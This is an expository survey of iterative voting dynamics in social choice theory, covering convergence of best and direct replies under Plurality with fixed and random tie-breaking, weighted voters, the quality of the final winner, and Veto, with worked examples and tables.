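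This descent also explains why best replies cannot cycle from the truthful state, where every voter votes for her favourite candidate. Suppose a voter is the first to desert the current winner. All earlier moves were loser-to-winner moves and hence direct, so the current winner, for whom she votes, is her favourite contender. Any candidate she could make the winner by leaving is also a contender, and she likes that candidate less, so she has no reason to move. Hence nobody ever deserts a winner, and every best reply is a loser-to-winner move. Since a voter can desert each candidate only once, the run takes at most mn steps, the bound that Meir and colleagues give for the truthful state. In fact, (m − 2)n steps are enough, because each voter's ballot starts at the top of her ranking and never reaches the bottom. The six voters who desert candidate a use exactly that many.

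Meir and colleagues state the mn bound for all direct replies, but their argument works only for direct best replies. They assume that no voter makes a winner-to-winner move on a run from the truthful state. In the three-voter example, which starts from the truthful state, voter 1 can open with a move from d to b and then make a winner-to-winner move from b to a. Both moves are direct.

The next table lists what each restriction guarantees when voters have equal weight. The second-to-last column gives the bounds of Meir and colleagues and of Reyhani and Wilson, and the last gives the smaller bounds that come from counting voter by voter.

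| Starting state | Permitted replies | Does every run end? | Published bound | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | all improving replies | no | | |
| any | all best replies | no | | |
| any | direct replies | yes | m²n² | (m² − 1)n |
| any | direct best replies | yes | m + (m − 1)n | (m − 1)n |
| truthful | all improving replies | no | | |
| truthful | direct replies | yes | m²n² | (m² − 1)n |
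| truthful | all best replies | yes | mn | (m − 2)n |

### Ties that follow no order

Adjusted scores exist only if the tie-breaking rule ranks the candidates. A deterministic rule could instead name a winner for each possible tie separately, without following any ranking. Lev and Rosenschein (2016), in *Convergence of Iterative Scoring Rules*, showed that such a rule can prevent convergence even when voters start from the truthful state and play only best replies.

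Their example for Plurality has two voters and four candidates. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, d, and voter 2 ranks them c, d, b, a. In a tie between two candidates, c beats a, b beats c, d beats b, a beats d, b beats a, and c beats d.

| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | c | voter 1 moves from a to b |
| b, c | b | voter 2 moves from c to d |
| b, d | d | voter 1 moves from b to a |
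| a, d | a | voter 2 moves from d to c |

The first row is the truthful state, and the last change leads back to it. Every change is both a best reply and direct, so neither of the restrictions that prevent cycles under a fixed order prevents this one.

Choosing different replies doesn't end the sequence either. Only two of the four states offer a choice. At (b, d), voter 1 could move to c, but she would then improve by moving to a, which leads to (a, d). At (a, d), voter 2 could move to b, but she would then improve by moving to c, which leads to (a, c). No other improving reply exists at any of these states. So no sequence of improving replies from the truthful state ends, and Plurality with this tie-breaking is not even weakly acyclic. Meir and colleagues had used a slightly altered version of the example to show that the rule is not order-free acyclic.

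Lev and Rosenschein prove the same kind of result for every scoring rule, including Plurality and Veto. Under a scoring rule, a ballot gives each candidate points that depend only on her place in the voter's ranking. For each scoring rule, some deterministic way of breaking ties allows two voters to cycle through best replies from the truthful state.

The problem comes from the circular tie-breaks, in which a loses to c, c to b, b to d and d to a. A panel that settled each tie by majority vote could produce such a circle, because majority preferences can be circular even if each member's ranking is consistent. If one person breaks all the ties according to her own ranking, no circle is possible. Lev and Rosenschein mention television elimination shows, which usually leave ties to a single judge.

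### How good is the final winner?

Even if every run must end, the order of moves can decide who wins. Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, give an example with nine voters. Three rank the candidates a > c > b, two b > c > a, one b > a > c, and three c > b > a. Each candidate starts with three votes, and a wins the tie. If one of c's supporters moves first, she votes for b, who then wins with four votes to a's three and c's two. No voter can improve on that result. If a supporter of b who prefers c to a moves first instead, she makes c the winner. The voter who ranks b > a > c then moves to a, and the last supporter of b moves to c, making c the final winner. Such outcomes are hard to predict in general. Kavner and Xia cite a 2015 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that deciding whether a given state is an equilibrium that voters can reach in this way is NP-complete.

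Brânzei and colleagues asked how much worse the final winner can be than the truthful winner. They measure a candidate's quality by her truthful score, the number of voters who rank her first. A unanimous vote for a hated candidate is also an equilibrium, so they consider only equilibria that voters can reach from the truthful state through best replies. The dynamic price of anarchy is the largest possible ratio of the truthful winner's score to the final winner's truthful score, and its additive version is the largest possible difference between the two scores.

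Under Plurality, the number of voters who truthfully rank the final winner first is at most one below the number for the truthful winner. From the truthful state, every best reply switches a vote from a losing candidate to one who then wins, so the current winner never loses supporters and the winning score never falls. A candidate gains her first extra vote only when she becomes the winner, and for this she must already be within one vote of the top. A candidate who starts two or more votes behind therefore never wins. With 100 voters and four candidates, the truthful winner has at least 25 first places, so the final winner has at least 24.

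This measure depends only on voters' first choices. Kavner and Xia instead give each voter a utility of uᵢ if the candidate she ranks i-th wins, and add these up over all voters. In the worst case, this total falls by an amount proportional to the number of voters, which is at least (u₂ − uₘ)(n/m − 2) and at most nu₁.

Their construction gives the following election with 20 voters and three candidates.

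| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | a, c, b |
| 7 | b, a, c |
| 2 | c, a, b |
| 4 | c, b, a |

The truthful scores are 7 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c, so a wins on the tie-break. Supporters of c then switch, one at a time, to whichever of a and b they prefer. Only two of them prefer a, so b eventually wins by ten votes to nine. Judged by truthful first places, b is as good a winner as a, since each has seven. But if a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, a scores 23 and b only 18.

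Kavner and Xia prove that if only two candidates can win with at most one extra vote, the final winner after voters revise their votes is the one more voters prefer. In this example, 11 voters prefer b to a and nine prefer a to b, so b wins. But many of the 11 prefer b only slightly, while most of the nine rank b last.

For the average case, Kavner and Xia also assume that every voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random, a model known as impartial culture. Revising votes then raises the expected total utility by at least a constant, whatever the order of moves. With n voters, the probability of a tie between two leaders is of order 1/√n. The voters who support neither leader split at random between the two, typically with a majority of order √n. If this majority favours the truthful winner, revising does not change the result. If it favours the other candidate, revising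 makes that candidate win, with an average gain of order √n. Multiplying this gain by the probability of a tie gives a constant. Close races between three or more candidates are rarer, and their effect on the average vanishes as n grows. The gain per voter is small, because a constant total is spread over n voters.

Real preferences rarely resemble impartial culture, and the result does not hold for all other distributions. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) studies a model with three candidates in which a voter has the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a with probability p each, where p is between one third and one half. The rankings c, b, a and c, a, b share the remaining probability equally, and the other two never occur. In large electorates with an odd number of voters, revising still raises expected utility, provided voters value a second place above a third.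 With an even number, it raises expected utility if p is below 0.4 and lowers it if p is above 0.4.

The sign can change because a's supporters rank b second, while b's supporters rank a last. A switch from a to b therefore brings a large gain, and a switch from b to a brings an equally large loss. The two switches are almost equally likely, so these effects nearly cancel, and the small remainder can be positive or negative.

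## Plurality with voters of unequal weight

Shareholders usually have one vote per share, and in some assemblies each delegation votes as a bloc. If all voters have equal weight, every run of direct replies under Plurality ends. This guarantee fails with three voters of unequal weight, even if they start by voting truthfully.

### A cycle of direct replies

In their 2010 paper, Meir and colleagues stated without proof that such a cycle exists, and later published the following example. Candidates a, b, c and d have 0, 1, 2 and 3 fixed votes, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 1 has weight 1 and ranks the candidates c, d, b, a. Voter 2 has weight 2 and ranks them b, c, a, d. Voter 3 has weight 3 and ranks them a, b, c, d.

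| Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Scores of a, b, c, d | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, b, a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a | voter 1 moves from c to d |
| d, b, a | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d | voter 2 moves from b to c |
| d, c, a | 3, 1, 4, 4 | c | voter 3 moves from a to b |
| d, c, b | 0, 4, 4, 4 | b | voter 1 moves from d to c |
| c, c, b | 0, 4, 5, 3 | c | voter 2 moves from c to b |
| c, b, b | 0, 6, 3, 3 | b | voter 3 moves from b to a |

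The first row is the truthful state, and the last change leads back to it. All six changes are best replies as well as direct ones.

Meir and colleagues add that the moving voter has only one direct reply at each step, so that no further restriction on direct replies could remove the cycle. However, the voter has another direct reply in each of the first two rows. In the first, voter 1 could also vote for b, since b would win with four votes and she prefers b to a. In the second, voter 2 could also vote for a, since a would win with five votes and she prefers a to d.

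Under either alternative, the voters still cycle if the scheduler picks the same voter again. After moving to b, voter 1 can improve only by moving to d, which leads to the second row. After moving to a, voter 2 can improve only by moving to c, which leads to the third row. So Meir and colleagues are still correct that, whichever direct replies the voters choose, some order of moves keeps them going forever.

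The run ends after one move if voter 2 instead moves first from the truthful state. She switches from b to c, who wins with five votes. Voter 1 then has her favourite, and neither of the other voters can bring about a winner they like better.

### Why two voters cannot cycle this way

Including the tie-breaking fractions, the winner's scores in the six rows are 3.6, 4, 4.2, 4.4, 5.2 and 6.4. The score rises at every step until voter 3 takes her three votes away from b, which brings it back to 3.6. She can stop voting for the winner because she was already voting for b when voter 2 just made b win.

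Meir and colleagues proved that two voters of any weights, with any number of fixed votes, always reach an equilibrium if they either make direct replies or start from the truthful state. If neither condition holds, even two voters of equal weight can cycle.

Suppose there is a cycle of direct replies, and call an unbroken series of moves by one voter a turn. One voter's improving replies cannot form a cycle alone, so both voters must move. We can replace each turn with a single move to its last ballot, because this move is also a direct reply.

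Suppose voter 1 has just finished a turn by making x the winner. She votes for x, while voter 2 still votes for the previous winner, whom he elected in his last turn. When voter 2 moves to y, he takes no votes from x, so y can win only by overtaking x, and the winner's adjusted score rises. The same happens at every turn, which is impossible in a cycle.

In the original proof, the winner's score rises with every step after the first, but this is true only if the voters alternate. If voters 1 and 3 keep their votes from the second row of the three-voter game while voter 2 moves to a and then to c, the winning score goes from four to five and back to four. Treating each turn as one move closes this gap.

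The argument also limits the length of a run. After the first turn, a voter of weight wᵢ who ends a turn on candidate y makes y win with ŝ(y) + wᵢ votes. She cannot end another turn on y, since the winning score has risen, and she never elects her least favourite candidate. So there are at most 2(m − 1) turns after the first, or 2m − 1 in all. If voters make direct best replies, each turn is a single move, which agrees with Meir and colleagues' bound of 2m steps. With other direct replies, a turn can contain up to m − 1 moves, so the argument gives a weaker bound of (2m − 1)(m − 1) steps.

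For runs that start from the truthful state, it is enough to show that two voters never make an indirect reply.

- If the voter has not moved before, she is voting for her favourite. That candidate must be losing, since otherwise she would have no reason to move.
- If she has moved before, she is voting for the candidate she elected at the end of her last turn. The other voter has since replaced that candidate with someone he prefers, so again she is voting for a loser.

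Since her vote is with a loser, the current winner, w, would also win if she did not vote. An indirect reply moves her vote to another loser, which has the same effect as not voting, so at any point in her turn it would make w win. This would not be an improvement, because her replies so far have only replaced w with candidates she prefers. Every improving reply is therefore direct, and the run ends by the first proof.

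### Weakly but not order-free acyclic

Kukushkin asked whether a game form can be weakly acyclic without being order-free acyclic. The three-voter game comes close to showing that it can, because some orders of moves lead to an equilibrium and others keep the voters on the cycle. But order-free acyclicity also allows indirect replies, and one of these breaks the cycle.

In the fifth row, voter 2 wants b to beat c. She can move her two votes from c to a instead of to b, and b then wins by four votes to three. Only voter 3 can improve on this, by moving to a, which gives a five votes. Voter 2 then returns to c, who wins with five votes, and nobody has an improving reply. If voter 2 always makes this indirect move in the fifth row, and all other replies are direct best replies, every run of the game ends, whatever the starting state or the order of moves.

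Meir and colleagues therefore limit the ballots. Voter 1 may vote only for c or d, voter 2 only for b or c, and voter 3 only for a, b or d. The weights and fixed scores stay the same. This leaves a game form with twelve states, and the table shows who wins in each.

| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 votes a | Voter 3 votes b | Voter 3 votes d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c, b** | a | b | d |
| **d, b** | d | b | d |
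| **d, c** | c | b | d |
| **c, c** | c | c | d |

All six states of the cycle are still available. Voters 1 and 2 now have only one other ballot each, so they have no choice of reply. Voter 3 has two others, but she never wants to vote for d, because that would elect her least favourite candidate. With the original preferences, each of the six moves is therefore the mover's only improving reply. No restriction on replies can break the cycle, so the game form is not order-free acyclic.

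To show that it is weakly acyclic, we need a path to an equilibrium for each of the 24³ = 13,824 combinations of preferences, but the table allows very few cycles. We first set aside voter 3's ballot d, which leaves eight states. From (d, b, b), the only change of a single ballot that gives a different winner leads to (d, b, a). From (c, c, a), the only such change leads to (c, b, a). A move and its reversal cannot both be improvements for the same voter, so a cycle must enter and leave each of its states by different routes. Neither of these two states can therefore be on a cycle.

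The other six states are those of the original cycle. Each is connected to exactly two of the others, so the voters can only go round all six, in one direction or the other. Adding ballot d creates no cycle that avoids these states. Whenever voter 3 votes for d, d wins whatever the others do, so only voter 3 can make the next move, and she could have switched directly to her next ballot without voting for d first.

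We still need to find a way out of the cycle. Voter 3 makes two of the six moves, one that changes the winner between c and b and one that changes it between b and a. She must rank a above b and b above c if the cycle runs in the original direction, and the reverse if it runs in the opposite direction. How she can leave the cycle depends on where she ranks d.

| Voter 3's preferences | State where she leaves | Her new ballot | Equilibrium | Winner |
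|---|---|---|---|---|
| b above d | (d, b, a), where d wins | b | (d, b, b) | b |
| d above both a and b | (c, b, b), where b wins | d | (c, b, d) | d |
| a above d, and d above b | (d, c, b), where b wins | d | (d, c, d) | d |

In the first case, neither voter 1 nor voter 2 can stop b from winning at (d, b, b), and voter 3's other ballots would both elect d. In the second case, only voter 3 can change the winner at (c, b, d), and she could only make a or b win instead of d, both of which she likes less.

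In the third case, voter 3 ranks a above d and d above b, so she ranks a above b, and the cycle must run in the original direction. She therefore also ranks b above c. At (d, c, d), her other ballots would elect c or b, and she prefers d to both.

These cases cover every ranking that allows a cycle. From any state, the voters can keep making improving replies until they reach either an equilibrium or the cycle. If they reach the cycle, voter 3 can lead them from it to an equilibrium. The game form is weakly but not order-free acyclic, so the answer to Kukushkin's question is yes.

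The construction needs voter 3's ballot d, even though it is useless to her under the original preferences. Without it, the cycle would have no exit if voter 3 preferred d to b and voter 2 preferred a to c, so the game form would not be weakly acyclic either.

Meir's *Strong and Weak Acyclicity in Iterative Voting* had earlier given a different answer, based on Plurality with random tie-breaking. The outcome under that rule is a set of tied candidates, and with four candidates there are 15 possible sets. A voter's ranking of the candidates restricts how she can rank these sets, whereas Kukushkin's definition covers every ranking of the outcomes. Meir and colleagues therefore regarded that answer as partial. The game form with twelve states has a single winner in each state and allows every ranking. But this rule is artificial, since no real election would forbid one voter to support a and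 another to support d.

### The open conjectures

Meir and colleagues conjecture that weighted Plurality with all ballots available and a fixed tie-breaking order is weakly acyclic, even if voters make only direct replies.

The proof for equal weights does not apply here, because a heavy voter can make a candidate competitive again after another voter has abandoned it. In the second row of the cycle, voter 2 leaves the losing candidate b, who drops from three votes to one while the winner has four. Voter 3 moves next and gives b three votes, and b wins. Two moves later, voter 2 votes for b again.

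Meir and colleagues say that, even with only two different weights, a voter may return to a candidate she deserted, whichever scheduler chooses the order of moves. We therefore cannot prove the conjecture of weak acyclicity by choosing an order in which each voter abandons candidates one by one until none are left.

They also conjecture that no restriction on replies makes weighted Plurality order-free acyclic with more than two voters. The cycle in the first table shows that any successful restriction would have to include indirect replies, though in the three-voter game a single one is enough. Meir considers indirect replies unnatural, since a direct reply would always give the same result. That is a reason to doubt that real voters would follow such a restriction, but one could still exist. If both conjectures are true, weighted Plurality separates weak from order-free acyclicity without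 the artificial limits on ballots.

Neither conjecture appears to have been settled. The abstract of the 2017 journal version, *Iterative voting and acyclic games* (Jennings, Meir and colleagues), reports a separation between the two kinds of acyclicity but no result on weighted voters. *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting* (Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether groups of weighted voters can follow a cycle of a given length. This result concerns voters who move together, so it does not establish whether voters who move one at a time can always reach an equilibrium.

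## Plurality with ties broken at random

A fixed tie-breaking order favours some candidates over others. A random draw among the tied candidates treats them alike, but voters then have to compare lotteries as well as single winners. This creates cycles that can occur even when voters make only direct replies.

### Comparing tied candidates

The outcome of a state is now the set of all candidates with the highest score, each of whom wins with equal probability. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates a, b, c and compares a certain win for b with a tie between a and c. Meir (2016), in *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance*, shows that her ranking alone does not determine which she prefers. If a, b and c are worth 4, 2 and 1 to her, the tie is worth 2.5 on average and she prefers it, but if b is worth 3 instead of 2, she prefers b.

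Three axioms cover comparisons that a ranking does settle. In the examples, the voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d.

- Kelly's axiom (1977): if she prefers every candidate in one set to every candidate in another, she prefers the first set. She prefers {a, b} to {c, d}.
- Gärdenfors' axiom (1976): adding a candidate she likes better than all the others improves a set, and adding one she likes less than all the others makes it worse. She prefers {a, b} to {b}, and also to {a, b, c}.
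- Responsiveness (Roth, 1985): replacing one candidate with a better one improves a set. She prefers {a, c} to {b, c}.

The axioms reflect different beliefs about how the tie will be broken. Endriss (2013) explains in *Sincerity and manipulation under approval voting* that Kelly's axiom makes sense even if the voter knows nothing about the procedure. Gärdenfors' axiom, which implies Kelly's, fits a chairperson who picks the best tied candidate according to a fixed ranking that the voter may not know. Responsiveness is stronger still and fits a random draw in which each tied candidate has an equal chance.

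If we know how much each candidate is worth to the voter, we can compare any two sets by expected utility. The utility of a set W is the average

u(W) = (sum of u(c) over all candidates c in W) / |W|,

and this satisfies all three axioms whatever the numbers.

More axioms would settle more comparisons, but they soon conflict. Independence, for example, requires that adding the same new candidate to two sets never reverses the voter's preference between them. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) restates Kannai and Peleg's theorem that, with six or more candidates, no complete ranking of the sets satisfies both independence and Gärdenfors' axiom. Ranking sets by expected utility violates independence. If a, b and c have utilities 4, 2 and 1, the voter prefers {a, c} to {b}, because the averages are 2.5 and 2. Adding a candidate worth 10 to both sets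 changes the averages to 5 and 6, so she then prefers the second.

A direct reply is now a vote for a candidate who wins or ties for first place as a result. A voter who has an improving reply still always has a direct reply that is at least as good. If she can make W the set of winners by voting for a candidate outside W, she can vote for her favourite in W instead. That candidate then wins outright, which is at least as good for her as W.

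When voters have unequal weights, an equilibrium may not exist. In an example from the 2010 paper by Meir and colleagues, candidates a, b and c have 0, 1 and 3 fixed votes. Voter 1 has weight 5 and ranks them a, b, c, and voter 2 has weight 3 and ranks them b, c, a. In the truthful state (a, b), a wins with five votes. Voter 2 moves to c, who wins with six. Voter 1 moves to b, who ties with c at six. Voter 2 returns to b, who now wins outright, and voter 1 returns to a, restoring the truthful state. None of the five states outside this cycle is an equilibrium. The rest of this section therefore assumes that all votes count equally.

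### Best replies from the truthful state

Meir and colleagues proved that if voters start from the truthful state and make only best replies, every run ends within nm steps. The proof tracks a front group of candidates, made up of the winners, who have the highest score s, and the runners-up, who have s − 1 votes. Every best reply in such a run has three properties.

1. No candidate joins the front group.
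2. The voter's new candidate is her favourite in the new front group.
3. She likes her new candidate less than the one she left.

Suppose these properties have held so far, and a voter who votes for *a* is about to move. If this is her first move, *a* is her favourite of all the candidates. Otherwise, *a* was her favourite in the front group after her last move, and no candidate has joined the group since. Either way, she prefers *a* to every other candidate in the front group.

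Suppose first that a is losing. She can change the outcome only by voting for a winner or a runner-up. If she votes for a winner, that candidate wins outright with s + 1 votes, so she picks her favourite winner. The old winners then make up the new front group. If she votes for a runner-up y, y joins the tie. She must prefer y to every current winner. Otherwise she would prefer her favourite winner alone to the enlarged tie, and she could get that result by voting for that winner, or by keeping her current vote if there is only one winner. Responsiveness implies that y is also the best runner-up she can choose. No candidate joins the front group, and a leaves it if it was a runner-up.

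Now suppose a is one of several winners. If she votes for a runner-up, a worse candidate takes a's place in the tie. If she votes for anyone further behind, the tie loses her favourite. But she may gain by voting for another winner. For example, if a, b and c are tied and are worth 5, 4 and 0 to her, the tie is worth 3, and she gets 4 by moving from a to b. The 2016 proof by Meir and colleagues uses Gärdenfors' axiom to exclude such moves, but the axiom does so only in two-way ties. This gap does not affect the theorem. After such a move, the new front group consists of the old winners without a, and she has moved to her favourite among them, so the three properties still hold.

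Finally, suppose a is the only winner. Moving to a runner-up would elect someone she likes less. Moving to another candidate d could help her only if d is exactly two votes behind and she prefers d to a. Then a and d would each have s − 1 votes and would tie, along with any runners-up.

She cannot be in this position on her first move, because a is then her favourite. If she has moved before, d was outside the front group after her last move, so d was at least two votes behind and has gained none since. The winning score has not fallen, so it must be unchanged. But every best reply in the first two cases either raises the winning score or adds a candidate to the tie. Since a is winning alone with an unchanged score, nobody can have moved since her last move. She would therefore be moving twice in a row, and she could have voted for d the first time, so her last move was not a best reply,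 which contradicts our assumption.

Each voter's ballot only moves down her ranking, and the run takes at most (m − 2)n steps, as it does under a fixed tie-breaking order. Every final winner was at most one vote behind the leader in the truthful state, because the front group never grows.

### A cycle with no alternative replies

The starting state matters more than it does under a fixed order. In one game from the 2016 paper, three voters choose among candidates a, b, c and x, with no fixed votes. Their utilities are as follows.

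| | a | b | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Voter 2** | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| **Voter 3** | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

From the state (a, b, x), the voters can follow a six-step cycle. The last two columns give the moving voter's expected utility before and after her change.

| Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Winners | Next change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, x | a, b, x | voter 2 moves from b to x | 3.67 | 4 |
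| a, x, x | x | voter 3 moves from x to c | 4 | 4.67 |
| a, x, c | a, c, x | voter 1 moves from a to x | 3.67 | 4 |
| x, x, c | x | voter 2 moves from x to b | 4 | 4.67 |
| x, b, c | b, c, x | voter 3 moves from c to x | 3.67 | 4 |
| x, b, x | x | voter 1 moves from x to a | 4 | 4.67 |

A voter whose favourite is in a three-way tie with x and her least favourite switches her vote to x, so that x wins outright. Later, when her least favourite has lost its vote, she switches back to her favourite, which produces a tie she prefers to x winning alone.

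Each voter on the cycle has only one improving reply. In the first row, voter 2 could also vote for a, who would win outright and is worth 0 to her, or for c, which would give a tie worth 2.33. Both are worse than the 3.67 she has. In the second row, voter 3's other two ballots would give her 3 and 2.33 instead of 4. The remaining rows repeat these numbers with the voters in different roles. No restriction on replies can therefore break the cycle, so Plurality with random ties is not order-free acyclic.

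The cycle depends on the utilities as well as the rankings. If we change only the value of x, the cycle persists as long as each voter's utility for x is strictly between 3.5 and 5. In the 2010 version of the example, the utilities were 5, 4, 0 and 3 instead of 7, 3, 0 and 4, and in three of the six steps the voter had another equally good reply.

The truthful state, (a, b, c), is an equilibrium, since each voter gets 3.33 from the three-way tie and could get at most 3 by changing her ballot. But a truthful start prevents cycles only if every voter sticks to best replies. Meir and colleagues give each voter i an extra candidate dᵢ, worth 8 to her, and give a, b, c and x three fixed votes each. In the truthful state, the voters support their own extra candidates, and a, b, c and x tie with three votes each. Voter 3 moves to x, a direct reply that raises her utility from 3.5 to 4, although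 voting for c would have given her 7. Voter 2 then moves to b and voter 1 to a, both best replies. The voters are now in the first row of the cycle, with the three fixed votes added for each of a, b, c and x.

### A path to equilibrium from every state

The voters can leave the cycle at its first row if voter 3 moves from x to c before voter 2 moves, which takes them to the truthful state. Meir and colleagues proved that, with random ties and equal weights, every state has a sequence of direct replies that leads to an equilibrium, so the rule is weakly acyclic.

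The idea is to make one more voter truthful at a time, counting only the candidates who can still win. A candidate is alive if some sequence of direct replies makes her win or tie for first place. Two facts about scores help determine who is alive.

- A candidate is no longer alive if one rival has at least three more votes than she does, or two rivals have at least two more each. A single vote cannot then bring her level with the leader. The condition also survives every direct reply, by the same argument as the second statement in the proof for a fixed order.
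- If a voter leaves a losing candidate by a direct reply, that candidate is no longer alive. She ends up at least three votes behind a sole winner or at least two behind several tied ones.

The voters first make direct replies until neither the set of candidates who are alive nor the number of votes for the other candidates can shrink further. (The published proof omits this step, so a voter already counted as truthful could later have a candidate who is no longer alive.) If the voters reach an equilibrium along the way, we are done. Otherwise, only supporters of a current winner can still make direct replies, because leaving a losing candidate who is alive would shrink the set, and leaving one who is not alive would reduce the number of votes for such candidates.

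Now take a voter who does not vote for f, her favourite among the candidates who are alive. If f is tied for first place or one vote behind, she moves to f, which is an improvement by the three axioms. By the first fact, the only other possibilities are that f is the sole winner or that f is exactly two votes behind a sole winner.

In both situations, some supporter of the sole winner must have a direct reply, since the state is not an equilibrium. She is not voting truthfully among the candidates who are alive, because otherwise she would already have her favourite result. So her move does not make a truthful voter untruthful. If she leaves f, then f is tied or one vote behind. If f was two votes behind, her move may lower the winning score, which brings f within one vote of the lead, or it may give the lead to a candidate she prefers with the same winning score. Moves of the second kind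 shift a ballot to a candidate its voter ranks higher, so they cannot continue forever. Eventually f is close enough to the lead for our voter to move to f.

Each round of this procedure adds at least one truthful voter. Once every voter is truthful, their votes form the truthful state of an election among the candidates who are alive, and best replies lead from there to an equilibrium.

The voters therefore settle eventually if the order of moves is random. Meir and colleagues note that simulated voters almost always reach an equilibrium even under rules that don't guarantee it, and they believe weak acyclicity is an important part of the explanation.

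### Voters who move only when they are sure

The six-step cycle requires voters to make close comparisons between a certain winner and a tie. Reyhani and Wilson assume more cautious voters, who move only if the new lottery stochastically dominates the old one. For every k, the probability that one of the voter's k favourite candidates wins must be at least as high as before, and for some k it must be higher. Equivalently, the move must raise her expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

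For a voter who ranks the candidates a, b, c, a tie between a and b dominates both a certain win for b and a tie between a and c. Neither of the last two dominates the other, because a tie between a and c gives her a better chance of getting a but also a risk of getting c.

Such voters never start the six-step cycle. In the first row, voter 2 ranks the candidates b, x, c, a. She does not move, because a win for x would raise the probability that she gets one of her top two from two thirds to one but lower the probability that she gets b from one third to zero. But their caution may also make them stop too early. The second state, (a, x, x), is a voting equilibrium for them because no voter can change her vote to get an outcome that dominates the current one. It is not a Nash equilibrium for the utilities in the table, since voter 3 could raise her expected utility from 4 to 4.67.

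Meir showed that a change of one ballot is an improvement under stochastic dominance exactly when this follows from the axioms of Kelly and Gärdenfors together with responsiveness and transitivity. The restriction to one ballot is necessary. If a voter ranks six candidates p, q, r, t, v, w from best to worst, a tie between p and t stochastically dominates a tie among q, r, v and w, but the axioms do not imply this. Changing one ballot cannot turn one of these ties into the other, because it can only add, remove or replace one tied candidate unless there is a single winner before or after the change.

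An even more cautious voter expects some unknown fixed order, rather than a fair draw, to decide the tie. She moves only if the change is not worse for her under any order and is better under at least one. This is local dominance with uncertainty only about the tie-breaking, whereas the more general version also allows uncertainty about the scores. According to Meir and colleagues, a change of one ballot is an improvement in this sense exactly when it follows from the axioms of Kelly and Gärdenfors and transitivity, without responsiveness.

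The difference appears when a voter who ranks a, b, c can turn a tie between b and c into one between a and c. With a fair draw, this is an improvement for her. With an unknown order, she does not make this change, because if the order is b, c, a, the winner would go from b to c. She would still turn a win for b into a tie between a and b, because no order can make this worse for her.

Both kinds of voters reach a voting equilibrium from any starting state if they make direct best replies. They do so because they never switch their votes from a current winner to a candidate they like less.

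- If a voter leaves one tied winner for another, the second wins outright. This dominates the tie only if she likes the new winner at least as much as every tied candidate, including the one she left.
- If there were several winners and her new candidate was not one of them, it takes the place of the one she left. This dominates the old tie only if she prefers the new candidate.
- If she leaves a sole winner, her new candidate either wins outright or ties with the old winner and any runners-up. Again, she must prefer her new candidate.

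Therefore, whenever a voter leaves a winner by a direct reply, they switch to a candidate they prefer, and a losing candidate whom a voter leaves can never win again. The counting argument for a fixed order also applies here, so the run ends within (m² − 1)n steps, even if the direct replies are not best replies. For direct best replies, Reyhani and Wilson give the same bound as under a fixed order, and their proof has the same gap.

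The same argument covers voters who don't know the tie-breaking order, since every change they accept is also an improvement under stochastic dominance. Meir had already proved convergence for all direct replies by such voters in *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014).

Indirect replies can lead to a cycle even when voters are cautious. In another game by Meir and colleagues, b has one fixed vote and voter 1 votes for a throughout the following cycle. Voter 2 ranks the candidates b, a, c, and voter 3 ranks them c, b, a.

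| Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Scores of a, b, c | Winners | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | 2, 2, 0 | a, b | voter 2 moves from a to c |
| a, c, b | 1, 2, 1 | b | voter 3 moves from b to c |
| a, c, c | 1, 1, 2 | c | voter 2 moves from c to a |
| a, a, c | 2, 1, 1 | a | voter 3 moves from c to b |

All four changes are improvements under every tie-breaking order, and therefore under stochastic dominance too. The first is indirect, because voter 2 helps b by moving her vote from a to c. The third is direct but not a best reply, since she could have elected b. Meir and colleagues leave open whether sequences of best replies by these cautious voters always end when indirect replies are allowed.

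They also consider voters who rely on Kelly's axiom alone, and so accept a new set of winners only if they prefer every member of it to every member of the old set. Such a voter can never move to or from a tie, because if one ballot changes and either outcome is a tie, the old and new sets share at least one candidate. She can only switch her vote from a sole winner to a runner-up she prefers, so her ballot can only move up her ranking and there are no cycles. This result depends on the strict form of the axiom. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) uses a weaker form, in which the sets may share a candidate and a voter who prefers b to a also prefers {b} to {a, b} and {a, b} to {a}. All four changes in the last table satisfy the weaker form, so voters who follow it can cycle.

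## Veto, Borda and other rules

A Plurality ballot names only one candidate. Under most other rules, voters provide more information, which gives them more ways to change the result and makes cycles much harder to avoid.

A positional scoring rule consists of m numbers α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ, with α₁ > αₘ. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and the candidate in place j on her ballot gets αⱼ points from it. The candidate with the most points wins. The best-known scoring rules are:

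- Plurality: (1, 0, …, 0).
- Veto: (1, …, 1, 0). Only the last place matters, so each ballot counts against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins.
- k-approval: (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0), with k ones. Each voter gives one point to each of exactly k candidates.
- Borda: (m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0).

Plurality is k-approval with k = 1, and Veto is k-approval with k = m − 1. From here on, unless stated otherwise, all votes count equally and ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet.

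### Why Veto converges

A voter under Veto never has a choice between two new winners. Suppose b is winning and she currently vetoes a. If a and b are the same candidate, moving her veto only helps b, so she has no improving reply. Otherwise, she can move her veto to b or to a third candidate. In the second case, only a gains a point, so the winner is a or b. If a can overtake b this way, a also wins when she vetoes b, because b then has even fewer points. All her improving replies therefore elect the same candidate, and if she has any, vetoing b is one of them.

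Meir did not check whether the known convergence proofs for direct best replies extend to all direct replies. Under Veto, every improving reply is a best reply, so direct replies and direct best replies are the same.

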